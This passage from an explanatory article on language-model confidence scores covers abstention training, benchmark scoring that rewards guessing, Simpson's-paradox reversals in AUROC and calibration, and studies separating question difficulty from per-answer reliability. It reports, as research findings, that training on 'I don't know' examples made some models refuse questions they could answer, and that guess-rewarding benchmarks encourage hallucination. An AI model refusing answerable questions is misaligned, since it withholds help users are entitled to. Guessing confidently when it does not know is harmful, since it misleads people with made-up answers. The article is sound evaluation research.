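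The approach can only work if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It did so reasonably well, with AUROCs from 0.725 for Qwen3-8B to 0.858 for Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with correctness labels, using "I'm not sure" as the target whenever the model's answer was wrong. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, graded the answers to 700 test questions. The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong.

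| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Share answered, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The 95% intervals for training with and without labels overlap on every model. Asaria and colleagues describe the methods as on a par but note that this doesn't prove there is no difference. The test is also weak. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 56 questions and got about 16 wrong, so even a large difference could go unnoticed. The two methods were only roughly matched on the share of questions answered, which was about 15% to 50% with labels and 8% to 38% without, and answering fewer questions makes a low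 error rate easier to reach. Each model was trained only once per method.

The trained models make fewer errors than the untrained ones, by a margin much too large to be noise, but mostly because they decline to answer more often. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B got about 55% of the questions right when it answered all of them. After training, it got about 32% of them right.

A control experiment gave extra weight to the low-scoring questions during training, with an answer as the target instead of "I'm not sure". Errors did not decrease, so extra training on hard questions doesn't explain the improvement. The study didn't compare the method with the simplest alternative, applying a threshold to the same score without retraining the model, so it is unclear whether the training adds anything beyond convenience.

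The main limit of this method, as of any threshold on token probabilities, is confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items got a wrong answer with a score too high to flag. That figure must come from a looser setting than the one in the table, because no model there answered more than 38% of the questions. The method trains the model to repeat these errors. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which training on "I don't know" examples made models refuse questions they could have answered.

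### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most benchmarks set c to zero. They give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so by the threshold rule a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason hallucinations persist after post-training. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it scores 64 on average, with 36 errors. If it says "I don't know" to the other 40, it makes no errors but scores 60 and ranks lower. With c = 1, guessing would score 28 and abstaining would still score 60.

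Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than for an answer with errors. They conclude that adding a few special hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing over abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the rule into each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is the threshold rule solved for the penalty. A t of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school exams have long worked this way. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies by use, so Kalai and colleagues accept thresholds that may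 be somewhat arbitrary as long as the test states them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would add a calibration score next to the accuracy on every leaderboard, and they consider this compatible with stated thresholds.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, because under such scoring abstaining never scores higher than a guess with some chance of being right. But the paper doesn't measure how much benchmark scoring shapes the models. Stating a threshold in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

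Training can make a model respond to a stated threshold, though an early attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training method, which compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. If half the attempts are wrong and half abstain, then after subtracting the mean and dividing, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. This removes the effect of the penalty's size, which is the only thing that distinguishes one threshold from another.

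He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled the rewards to keep large penalties from destabilising training. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold.

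*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, adding a request for a confidence rating, five principles such as truthfulness and humility, and a list of payoffs: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". When abstaining earns g points, the rule becomes q > (c + g)/(1 + c), so under these payoffs the model should answer only when q is above 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether the answer it had withheld was right.

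On PopQA, the prompt cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. If the model had applied the 0.7 rule with accurate probabilities, its error rate would have been at most 30%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to that with 32%, while Llama 3 8B ended at 52%.

Zong and colleagues also compared the prompt with an ordinary threshold on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same number of questions. They measured how much more often each method withheld wrong answers than right ones, and reported an average improvement of 28.7%. That average combines a loss of 8% on GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% on Gemini and 78% on Llama, so most of it comes from Llama, a small, older model.

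Llama was also the only one of the three that returned token probabilities. With 45% of the questions answered, a threshold on the geometric mean of the token probabilities left 61% of the answers wrong, compared with 52% for the prompt. This is surprisingly poor, given how well token probabilities did on PopQA in Gabriel and Wang's tests and on the mixed questions of Asaria and colleagues. The reply format, which also asked for a confidence rating and sometimes a second guess, may have contributed.

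The size of the payoffs mattered less than it should under the rule. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.994. The share of wrong answers among those given barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. With that reward, the model should always abstain, however certain it is, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it could get right.

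## How can an average and its items point in opposite directions?

A model's confident answers can be right more often than its less confident ones on hard questions, and also on easy questions, yet right less often when the same answers are pooled. An average can also mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel, or because one extreme value outweighs many small ones.

### When combining groups reverses a relation

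Here are invented results for 100 hard and 100 easy questions. "High confidence" means an MSP above some cut-off.

| Question set | High-confidence answers that are right | Low-confidence answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Both | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

In each set, high-confidence answers are right ten percentage points more often than low-confidence ones, but in the combined data they are right 30 points less often. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

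The pooled accuracies are weighted averages of the accuracies in the two sets, and the weights differ between the columns:

high confidence: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%

low confidence: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80% = 75%

Hard questions account for 90% of high-confidence answers but only 10% of low-confidence ones, so the pooled figures mainly compare hard questions with easy ones. If both groups were split evenly between hard and easy questions, high-confidence answers would be 65% accurate and low-confidence answers 55%, and high confidence would keep its ten-point lead.

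The AUROC also reverses: with high confidence scored as 1 and low confidence as 0, it is 0.52 on the hard set and 0.53 on the easy set, but 0.34 on all the answers together. An analyst who saw only the last number might treat low confidence as the sign of a correct answer, which would be worse than chance on both sets.

A model could be more confident on harder questions. It can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when a question invites a common misconception, and a low probability to a correct answer when a question has several valid ones, as in *Why Don't You Know?*. A benchmark that mixed these two kinds of question could produce results like those in the table.

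The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives two conditions that each rule out a reversal. The first is that hard questions make up the same share of the high-confidence and low-confidence answers, because the weights are then equal. The second is that high-confidence answers do better in their worst set than low-confidence answers do in their best. The table doesn't meet the second condition, since low-confidence answers to easy questions (80%) do better than high-confidence answers to hard ones (40%).

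The encyclopedia also cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That figure is a weak guide to benchmarks, which are not random tables. Two question sets often differ in difficulty and typical confidence, and a reversal requires both.

Decisions to abstain can reverse in the same way. Suppose a developer uses a plain prompt for some questions and, for others, a cautious prompt that encourages the model to decline when unsure. These counts are also invented.

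| Prompt | High-confidence questions declined | Low-confidence questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Plain | 1 of 20 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 41 of 100 (41%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Under either prompt, the model abstains more often on low-confidence questions, as a developer would want. In the combined data, however, it seems to abstain more often on high-confidence questions, because the cautious prompt raises the abstention rate at both confidence levels and 80 of the 100 high-confidence questions come with that prompt. This uneven split could occur if the developer used the cautious prompt for medical questions and the model's probabilities were higher on medicine than on other topics.

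An analysis like this also needs a confidence score for the declined questions. Researchers can get one by asking the model for its best guess each time it declines to answer, as Zong and colleagues did.

### Reversals, disappearances and weaker relations

The statistician Karl Pearson described a version of this effect in 1899, before it had its current name, and George Udny Yule described another in 1903 in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, has an example with 100 male and 100 female hospital patients. The death rate is 30% for the men and 60% for the women, and doctors give a new treatment to 80% of the men and 40% of the women. If the treatment does nothing, 24 of the 80 treated men and 24 of the 40 treated women die, which is 40% of everyone treated. Among the untreated, 6 of 20 men and 36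 of 60 women die, which is 52.5%. The treatment appears to save lives because men, who had the lower death rate, made up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated.

Simpson's paradox is named after the author of *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951). *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) credits the name to a 1972 paper by Blyth. In Simpson's own medical example, the treatment's benefit disappears in the combined data but does not turn into harm. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recover, compared with 4 of 7 untreated patients (62% and 57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recover, compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients (44% and 40%). Overall, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recover, so both rates are 50%.

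An example with a true reversal had already appeared in 1934, in a logic exercise by Nagel and Cohen. The most famous case is a 1975 study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell of possible sex bias in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives a simplified version with two faculties and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Faculty A admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and faculty B admits 33% of women and 20% of men. But faculty B rejects most applicants, and 300 women apply to it compared with 100 men, so the university as a whole admits 78% of women and 84% of men.

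Researchers use the name "Simpson's paradox" for several patterns that support different conclusions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "association reversal" covers relations that vanish as well as those that change sign. Yule's association paradox is the case in which no group shows a relation but the combined data do, as in the hospital example. The broadest term, the amalgamation paradox, applies whenever the overall relation is stronger, or weaker, than the relation in every group. A relation that is weaker within groups can therefore count as a paradox even if it keeps the same direction.

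In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, replaced one word of each model's written reasoning with its opposite, and measured how far the logprob of the original answer fell. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the logprob fell further in languages where the models were less confident in their answers. The correlation across the eight language averages was −0.97, but within languages it averaged −0.01. Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox, though they make clear that the relation mostly disappears within languages and does not reverse. Among answers in Yoruba, for example, confidence hardly predicts how much an answer depends on the reasoning.

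*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) analyzes language models on African-language texts and reports pooled correlations before and after controlling for language. One weakened from 0.296 to 0.061 but stayed positive. Another changed sign, from 0.050 to −0.027, but both values are so close to zero that the change means little without a margin of error. A third went from −0.009 to −0.127, so pooling had hidden a relation that existed within languages.

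Some researchers use the term "Simpson's paradox" even more loosely. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Among people who also saw the model's confidence, accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers analyzed the model's high-confidence and low-confidence predictions separately, neither improvement was significant, and they described this as Simpson's paradox.

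An effect can lose statistical significance when the data are split, even if its size stays the same. Suppose the overall gain is 5 points with a standard error of 2. That is 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the usual level. With half the data, the standard error rises to about 2.8, so each half could show the same 5-point gain and not be significant, at only 1.8 standard errors. Papantonis and Belle found a real difference between groups, in that the help worked best when people were unsure and the model was confident, but no relation reversed.

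### Difficulty mistaken for insight

A score's AUROC depends separately on how well the score detects when a model is making a mistake and how well it detects which questions are hard. A high AUROC may therefore show only that the score detects hard questions.

The pooled AUROC is an average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with ties counting as half. In some pairs, both answers are to the same question, and in the rest they are to different questions. If there are N_same pairs of the one kind, with an average of A_same, and N_diff pairs of the other, with an average of A_diff, then

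pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff).

A_same is the within-question AUROC and A_diff is the between-question AUROC. Writing λ for the share of pairs that come from one question, N_same / (N_same + N_diff), gives

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

Both Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give this formula. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions, each with ten answers. Nine answers to question 1 are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to question 2 is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. With ten correct and ten incorrect answers in all, there are 100 pairs:

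| Correct answer to | Incorrect answer to | Pairs | Result of each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is high, at 90/100 or 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is only 0.5 because all answers to the same question have the same score. Only 18 of the 100 pairs come from one question, so λ is 0.18, and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The score is useful for predicting which question the model will probably get right, but it is no better than chance for picking out the one correct answer to question 2.

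A small change to the invented scores makes the two results point in opposite directions. Suppose the nine correct answers to question 1 score 0.90 and the incorrect one scores 0.95, while the correct answer to question 2 scores 0.20 and the nine incorrect ones score 0.30. The incorrect answers now score higher within both questions, so the within-question AUROC is 0, and a system that kept the highest-scoring answer to each question would get both wrong. The pooled AUROC is still 0.81, because 81 of the 100 pairs compare a correct answer to question 1 with an incorrect answer to question 2, and the correct answer scores higher in all of them.

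The formula works for any grouping. In the earlier table of hard and easy questions, 41% of the pairs have both answers from the same set, and the AUROC for these pairs is 0.52. For pairs with one answer from each set, the AUROC is 0.22, because most low-confidence answers are to easy questions. The weighted average is 0.34, which is the pooled figure that seemed to show that confidence was a sign of error.

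With many questions, pairs from the same question hardly affect the pooled AUROC. If there are m questions with the same number of answers each, λ is at most 1/m, or 1% for 100 questions. If a score went from no better than chance to perfect at ranking answers to the same question, while its between-question AUROC stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would then rise by at most 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which used up to a few hundred questions per dataset, pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total on average.

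Most AUROCs in the literature come from studies in which a model answers each question once, so λ is exactly 0 and the AUROC only compares answers to different questions. Bulut points out that such a result alone can't show that a score contains any information about the particular attempt. A score that depends only on the question, for example on its length or topic, has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5 but can have a high pooled AUROC.

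One measure of difficulty has a within-question AUROC of 0 for arithmetical reasons. For each attempt, Bulut calculates the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, this share reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 without using any of the text of the answer being scored. But suppose a model gets six of ten attempts right. A correct attempt then scores 0.56, because five of the other nine are right, while an incorrect attempt scores 0.67, because six of the other nine are. Every incorrect attempt therefore scores higher than every correct one. This happens because the attempt's own result is left out, not because the measure contains misleading information about single attempts, so Bulut uses 0.5 as the neutral value instead.

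A within-question average also depends on its weights. The formula weights each question by its number of pairs, which is the number of correct answers multiplied by the number of incorrect ones. A question with five correct and five incorrect answers has 25 pairs, and one with nine correct answers and one incorrect has 9. If a score has an AUROC of 0.5 on the evenly split question and 0.9 on the other, weighting by pairs gives 0.61 and weighting the questions equally gives 0.70. Zhou and colleagues weight questions equally in their main results and by pairs in the decomposition. Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong have no pairs, so they don't count in the within-question figure, but they still count in the between-question one.

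Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure the same people repeatedly. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* notes that a pooled AUROC can mix how well a model predicts when a person is at risk with how much participants differ in their usual risk. The researchers therefore also calculated a separate AUROC for each participant who reported suicidal thoughts at some times and none at others.

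### Calibration errors that cancel

A model can look perfectly calibrated overall but be miscalibrated on every group of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, all with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the chemistry questions right. Its overall accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.2 on history and overconfident by 0.2 on chemistry.

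The errors cancel because all the answers fall into one bin. They would not cancel if the groups had different confidence levels and fell into different bins. Cancellation is therefore most likely when a score has few distinct values, or when two topics get equal confidence scores but differ in accuracy.

Errors in confidence that cancel in the average can still lower the system's score. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.67. Its confidence is always 0.7, so it answers everything and scores 140 − 2 × 60 = 20 points. It gains 90 − 20 = 70 points on history and loses 50 on chemistry. No confidence threshold could separate the two subjects, because every answer has the same confidence.

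Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define a stricter standard. An analyst first chooses a rule that assigns every pair of a question and an answer to one of a fixed number of groups. The score is QA-calibrated for those groups if

P(correct | confidence = p, group = s) = p for every confidence p and group s.

Ordinary calibration is the special case with only one group. The corresponding error measure is the average, over all answers, of

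|P(correct | confidence, group) − confidence|.

For the history and chemistry questions, the error measured within groups is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, while the pooled ECE is 0. When both use the exact confidence values, the within-group error can't be smaller than the pooled one, because pooling can cancel gaps of opposite sign but can't increase their average size. A model that is calibrated in every group is therefore calibrated overall, but the reverse isn't always true.

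An example from Manggala and colleagues shows that calibration error can depend on whether it is calculated for each user and then averaged, or calculated on all the answers together. One user asks two questions about countries and gets two wrong answers, while another asks two about politics and gets two right ones. The model's confidence is 0.8 in all four answers. The calibration error is 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second, which the paper averages to 0.5. If all four answers go into one bin, accuracy is 50% and the calibration error is only 0.3.

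Smaller groups can expose more errors, but they also contain more noise. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.7, the share of right answers will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 answers, it will differ by about 0.01. An analyst who splits a benchmark into hundreds of small topics will therefore measure a substantial calibration error even if there is none. If each group contained a single question with one fixed answer, only a confidence of 0 or 1 could be QA-calibrated, and a model would have to know every answer to meet that standard.

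Manggala and colleagues form groups automatically. They use a small language model to turn each question and its answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists, and then divide the lists into regions. Within each region, they sort labelled examples into bins and replace each confidence score with the accuracy in its bin. A second version shares information between regions, since some have few examples. In tests with stated confidence on five question sets, the corrections improved QA-calibration by about 10% to 40%. Temperature scaling with one constant could not fix the history and chemistry example, because it would move identical distributions by the same amount in both subjects.

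### When a few items dominate the average

Most items can move one way while their average moves the other, even if all the data are in one group. Suppose a researcher measures the probability that a model gives the correct answer to each of ten questions, before and after further training. These are invented results:

| | Each of nine questions | The tenth question | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
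| Logprob before | −0.2 | −1 | −0.28 |
| Logprob after | −0.1 | −4 | −0.49 |
| Probability before | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.774 |
| Probability after | 0.905 | 0.018 | 0.816 |

The mean logprob falls from −0.28 to −0.49, so the model appears to have become less confident in the correct answers, but the mean probability rises from 0.774 to 0.816, so it appears to have become more confident. The logprob and the probability change in the same direction on every question, and the averages move in opposite directions only because they give the tenth question different weight.

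On the logarithmic scale, the nine improvements add up to 0.9 and the one decline is 3. On the probability scale, the improvements add up to about 0.77 and the decline is 0.35. A probability can fall by no more than its starting value, but a logprob has no lower limit. When an already unlikely answer drops from 2% to 0.02%, its logprob falls by 4.6 while its probability falls by less than 0.02.

If the model samples one answer per question, the mean probability is the expected share of correct answers, which rises from 77% to 82%. The mean logprob is the negative of the loss that language models are trained to minimise, so its fall means that the loss on these ten answers has gone up. Readers need to know that nine questions improved a little and one got much worse, and a rise or fall in "average confidence" doesn't show this.

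Researchers use both scales. Zhou and colleagues describe existing methods that average the highest probability at each token, but use its logarithm in their own comparisons. Resck and colleagues mainly report drops in logprob, because a drop in probability can't be larger than the answer's original probability, which is lower in some languages. In their data, the two kinds of drop ranked individual answers almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. But averages also depend on the size of each change, as the ten questions show.

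Averages of ratios have a similar problem. An analyst can average the logprob over all the tokens in a dataset, or calculate a mean for each answer and then average the answers. Here are two invented prompts, each with one short and one long answer:

| | Mean logprob, 10-token answer | Mean logprob, 90-token answer | Average over answers | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.46 |
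| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Prompt A gives higher confidence per answer, and prompt B gives higher confidence per token. The average over tokens counts the long answer nine times as much as the short one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, study the general form of this difference. If item i has a numerator A_i and a denominator B_i, the two summaries are

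Σ A_i / Σ B_i and (1/n) Σ (A_i / B_i).

The ratio of the totals and the average of the per-item ratios are equal if every item has the same denominator or the same ratio, but they can differ otherwise. They are equal for ordinary accuracy because each question adds 1 to the denominator, but can differ for accuracy on answered questions because abstention changes the denominator. If a model answers 90 questions on one topic and gets 45 right, and answers 10 on another and gets them all right, its accuracy is 55% over all the answers but 75% as an average of the two topics. If the model abstained more on its weak topic, its accuracy over all the answers would rise without its answers getting any better.

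An average can also stay the same while its components change. The mean loss in logprob is 0.2 whether 40 of 100 answers lose 0.5 each or 10 lose 2 each, if the rest don't change. In the experiment by Resck and colleagues, this happened on questions that required mathematical or logical reasoning. In languages with more training text, fewer answers changed when the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning, but those that did change lost more probability. The two trends cancelled, so the average loss was about the same across languages.

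## What do studies find when they separate the two readings?

In reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, token probabilities indicate fairly well which questions a model is likely to get right, but are much worse for telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Zhou and colleagues tested both uses on the same responses. They gave five models 60 problems from a mathematics competition (AIME 2024 and 2025) and 198 science questions from GPQA, and generated 512 responses per question from each model. About 641,000 of the 660,480 responses contained a usable answer.

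They scored every token in four ways and averaged each score over the whole response. The first score is the logprob of the most probable token, and the second is the entropy with its sign reversed, so that higher means more certain. The other two also give weight to unlikely alternatives. The logit gap is the logit of the most probable token minus that of the 20th most probable, and self-certainty is the average negative logprob of the top 20 tokens.

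The logit gap can distinguish tokens that have the same logprob. A top token with a probability of 0.999 has a logprob of −0.001 whether the 20th token has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The logit gap between the two tokens is 13.8 in the first case and 20.7 in the second.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and question set, with every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer counting equally:

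| Score | Two answers to the same question | Answers to different questions | All pairs (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Top token's logprob | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The pooled figure nearly equals the one for different questions because about 99% of all the pairs are of that kind.

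Of the four scores, the top token's logprob is the closest to the MSP and the mean logprob. Its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.697, but it did hardly better than chance when comparing two answers to the same question. The AUROC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

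### Differences between models

Averages over five models hide a large exception. The next table weights questions equally and uses the C-index to measure how well scores rank whole questions. For two questions with different success rates, the C-index is the probability that the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average score. Random ranking would give 0.5 on both measures.

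| Model | Logit gap, same question | Logit gap, ranking questions | Top logprob, same question | Top logprob, ranking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |

On Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, a correct answer had a higher average logprob than a wrong answer to the same question about two times in three. On the other four models, the same score was at chance or slightly below it. Testing only Gemma 4 E4B would therefore have suggested that logprobs are a usable guide to single answers, even though no token score appeared usable on gpt-oss-20b.

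The difference between those two models appeared again in a separate collection of responses to the same questions, where the within-question AUROC of the logit gap was 0.699 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.499 for gpt-oss-20b. It is unclear why they differ. Gemma 4 E4B was the least accurate of the five models, but Qwen3-8B was the next least accurate and its logprobs performed at chance, so accuracy alone is a poor explanation.

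The two readings also use different questions, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong count only in the C-index, and they are often easy to rank. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs that had both right and wrong answers. The logit gap's C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, while its within-question value stayed at 0.615. The remaining difference of 0.051 has a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112, so it could be zero.

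For Gemma 4 26B the order reversed, with 0.498 for ranking questions and 0.568 within questions, though the interval is very wide. The difference remained for entropy and for the top token's logprob, mainly because these scores were so weak within questions. Hundreds of thousands of responses don't narrow these intervals much, because the number of questions limits the precision, and the two AIME sets have only 30 each.

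### How far difficulty alone can go

A predictor can reach a pooled AUROC above 0.8 without using any information about the answer being judged. Bulut's predictor, which uses only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem, reached 0.873 on the DeepSeek-R1 answers. For 92% of the 91,573 problems, there was only one other attempt, so the predictor usually recorded only whether that attempt was correct. Its AUROC was still higher than the pooled result of every score in Zhou and colleagues' study.

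The result isn't limited to mathematics. Bulut repeated the calculation on 64 GPQA questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered 256 times each, and the AUROC was 0.917. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.712 on GPQA. The models and the selection of questions differ, so the comparison is only rough, but difficulty alone would be enough to explain a token score's AUROC unless it were much higher than 0.712.

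Bulut's predictor can't be used in practice because it needs to know which of the other attempts were right. But its AUROC of 0.873 is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in published work on predicting success from a model's internal states.

Bulut also analyzed one such result in detail. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, made 256 attempts at each of 128 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted from the first four tokens of each attempt whether the final answer would be right. Because the probe used activations rather than logprobs, its failure doesn't directly show that logprobs fail. It does show that pooled and within-question figures can disagree for a signal that looked strong.

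The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919) on 1,024 attempts, eight per problem. This is close to the 0.84 in Joey David's earlier experiment, which Bulut was reconstructing. Within problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from chance. The within-problem figure uses all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, and these problems contained 94% of all the failures. Weighting by pairs gave 0.515, also indistinguishable from chance. A second probe, which seems to have used entropy, surprisal (the negative logprob of the token written) and the top token's probability, had a pooled AUROC of 0.647 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.490.

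The attempts came from the full-precision model, but Bulut recorded the activations by running their text through a compressed copy. The copy's most probable token matched the token in the text 90.6% of the time. Noise from this step could obscure a weak signal, but it can't easily explain why the same probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.496.

### Words, digits and the ends of words

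One reason for the weak results within questions might be that an average over thousands of tokens depends on the kind of text they contain. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 6.6 billion tokens by the characters in them. The typical probability of the top token, converted from logprobs, was about 0.77 for words, 0.89 for punctuation and formatting, 0.93 for mathematical symbols and 0.98 for tokens containing digits. Words ranked below the other three types for every model, question set and score. With these averages, increasing the share of digits from 20% to 40% in a response of only digits and words raises its geometric mean probability from 0.81 to 0.85.

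Words split into several tokens have a similar effect. In two-token words, the most likely token typically had a probability of about 0.80 at the first position and 0.98 at the second, much as "York" is nearly certain after "New".

Removing the predictable tokens hardly helps, which suggests that these effects are not masking a good signal. Keeping only the first piece of each divided word or number improved the within-question AUROC in six to eight of the 15 combinations, depending on the score, and by at most 0.003 on average. Leaving out digits and a few unclassified tokens improved it in eight or nine combinations, by at most 0.008 on average. For Gemma 4 26B, this second change also made the top token's logprob worse at ranking questions, lowering its C-index by 0.060.

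Averaging each of the four token types separately and then weighting them equally worked a little better. It raised the logit gap's within-question AUROC for four of the five models, including Gemma 4 26B, where it rose from 0.568 to 0.591. For the fifth, Gemma 4 E4B, which had one of the better signals to begin with, AUROC fell from 0.656 to 0.648. The mixture of token types distorts the average, but most of the signal's weakness has another cause.

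### Early tokens and late tokens

Where the tokens come in the response matters more than their type. These are Zhou and colleagues' results for the logit gap, averaged over all five models:

| Part of the response | Ranking questions (C-index) | Ranking answers to the same question (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

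Log-probabilities from the first 1,000 tokens rank questions almost as well as those from the whole response, but they don't predict which attempt at a question will succeed. Every attempt starts from the same question, so a hard question can lower the early log-probabilities in all of them, while the mistake that ruins one attempt may come much later.

Later tokens separate the attempts a little better. The AUROC within questions was highest, at 0.651, for the final 5% of a response. Using only the last 1,000 tokens raised this AUROC for the top token's logprob from 0.528 to 0.585, and improved it in 13 of the 15 combinations. For Gemma 4 26B's logit gap, however, the last 1,000 tokens did worse than the whole response (0.533 against 0.568).

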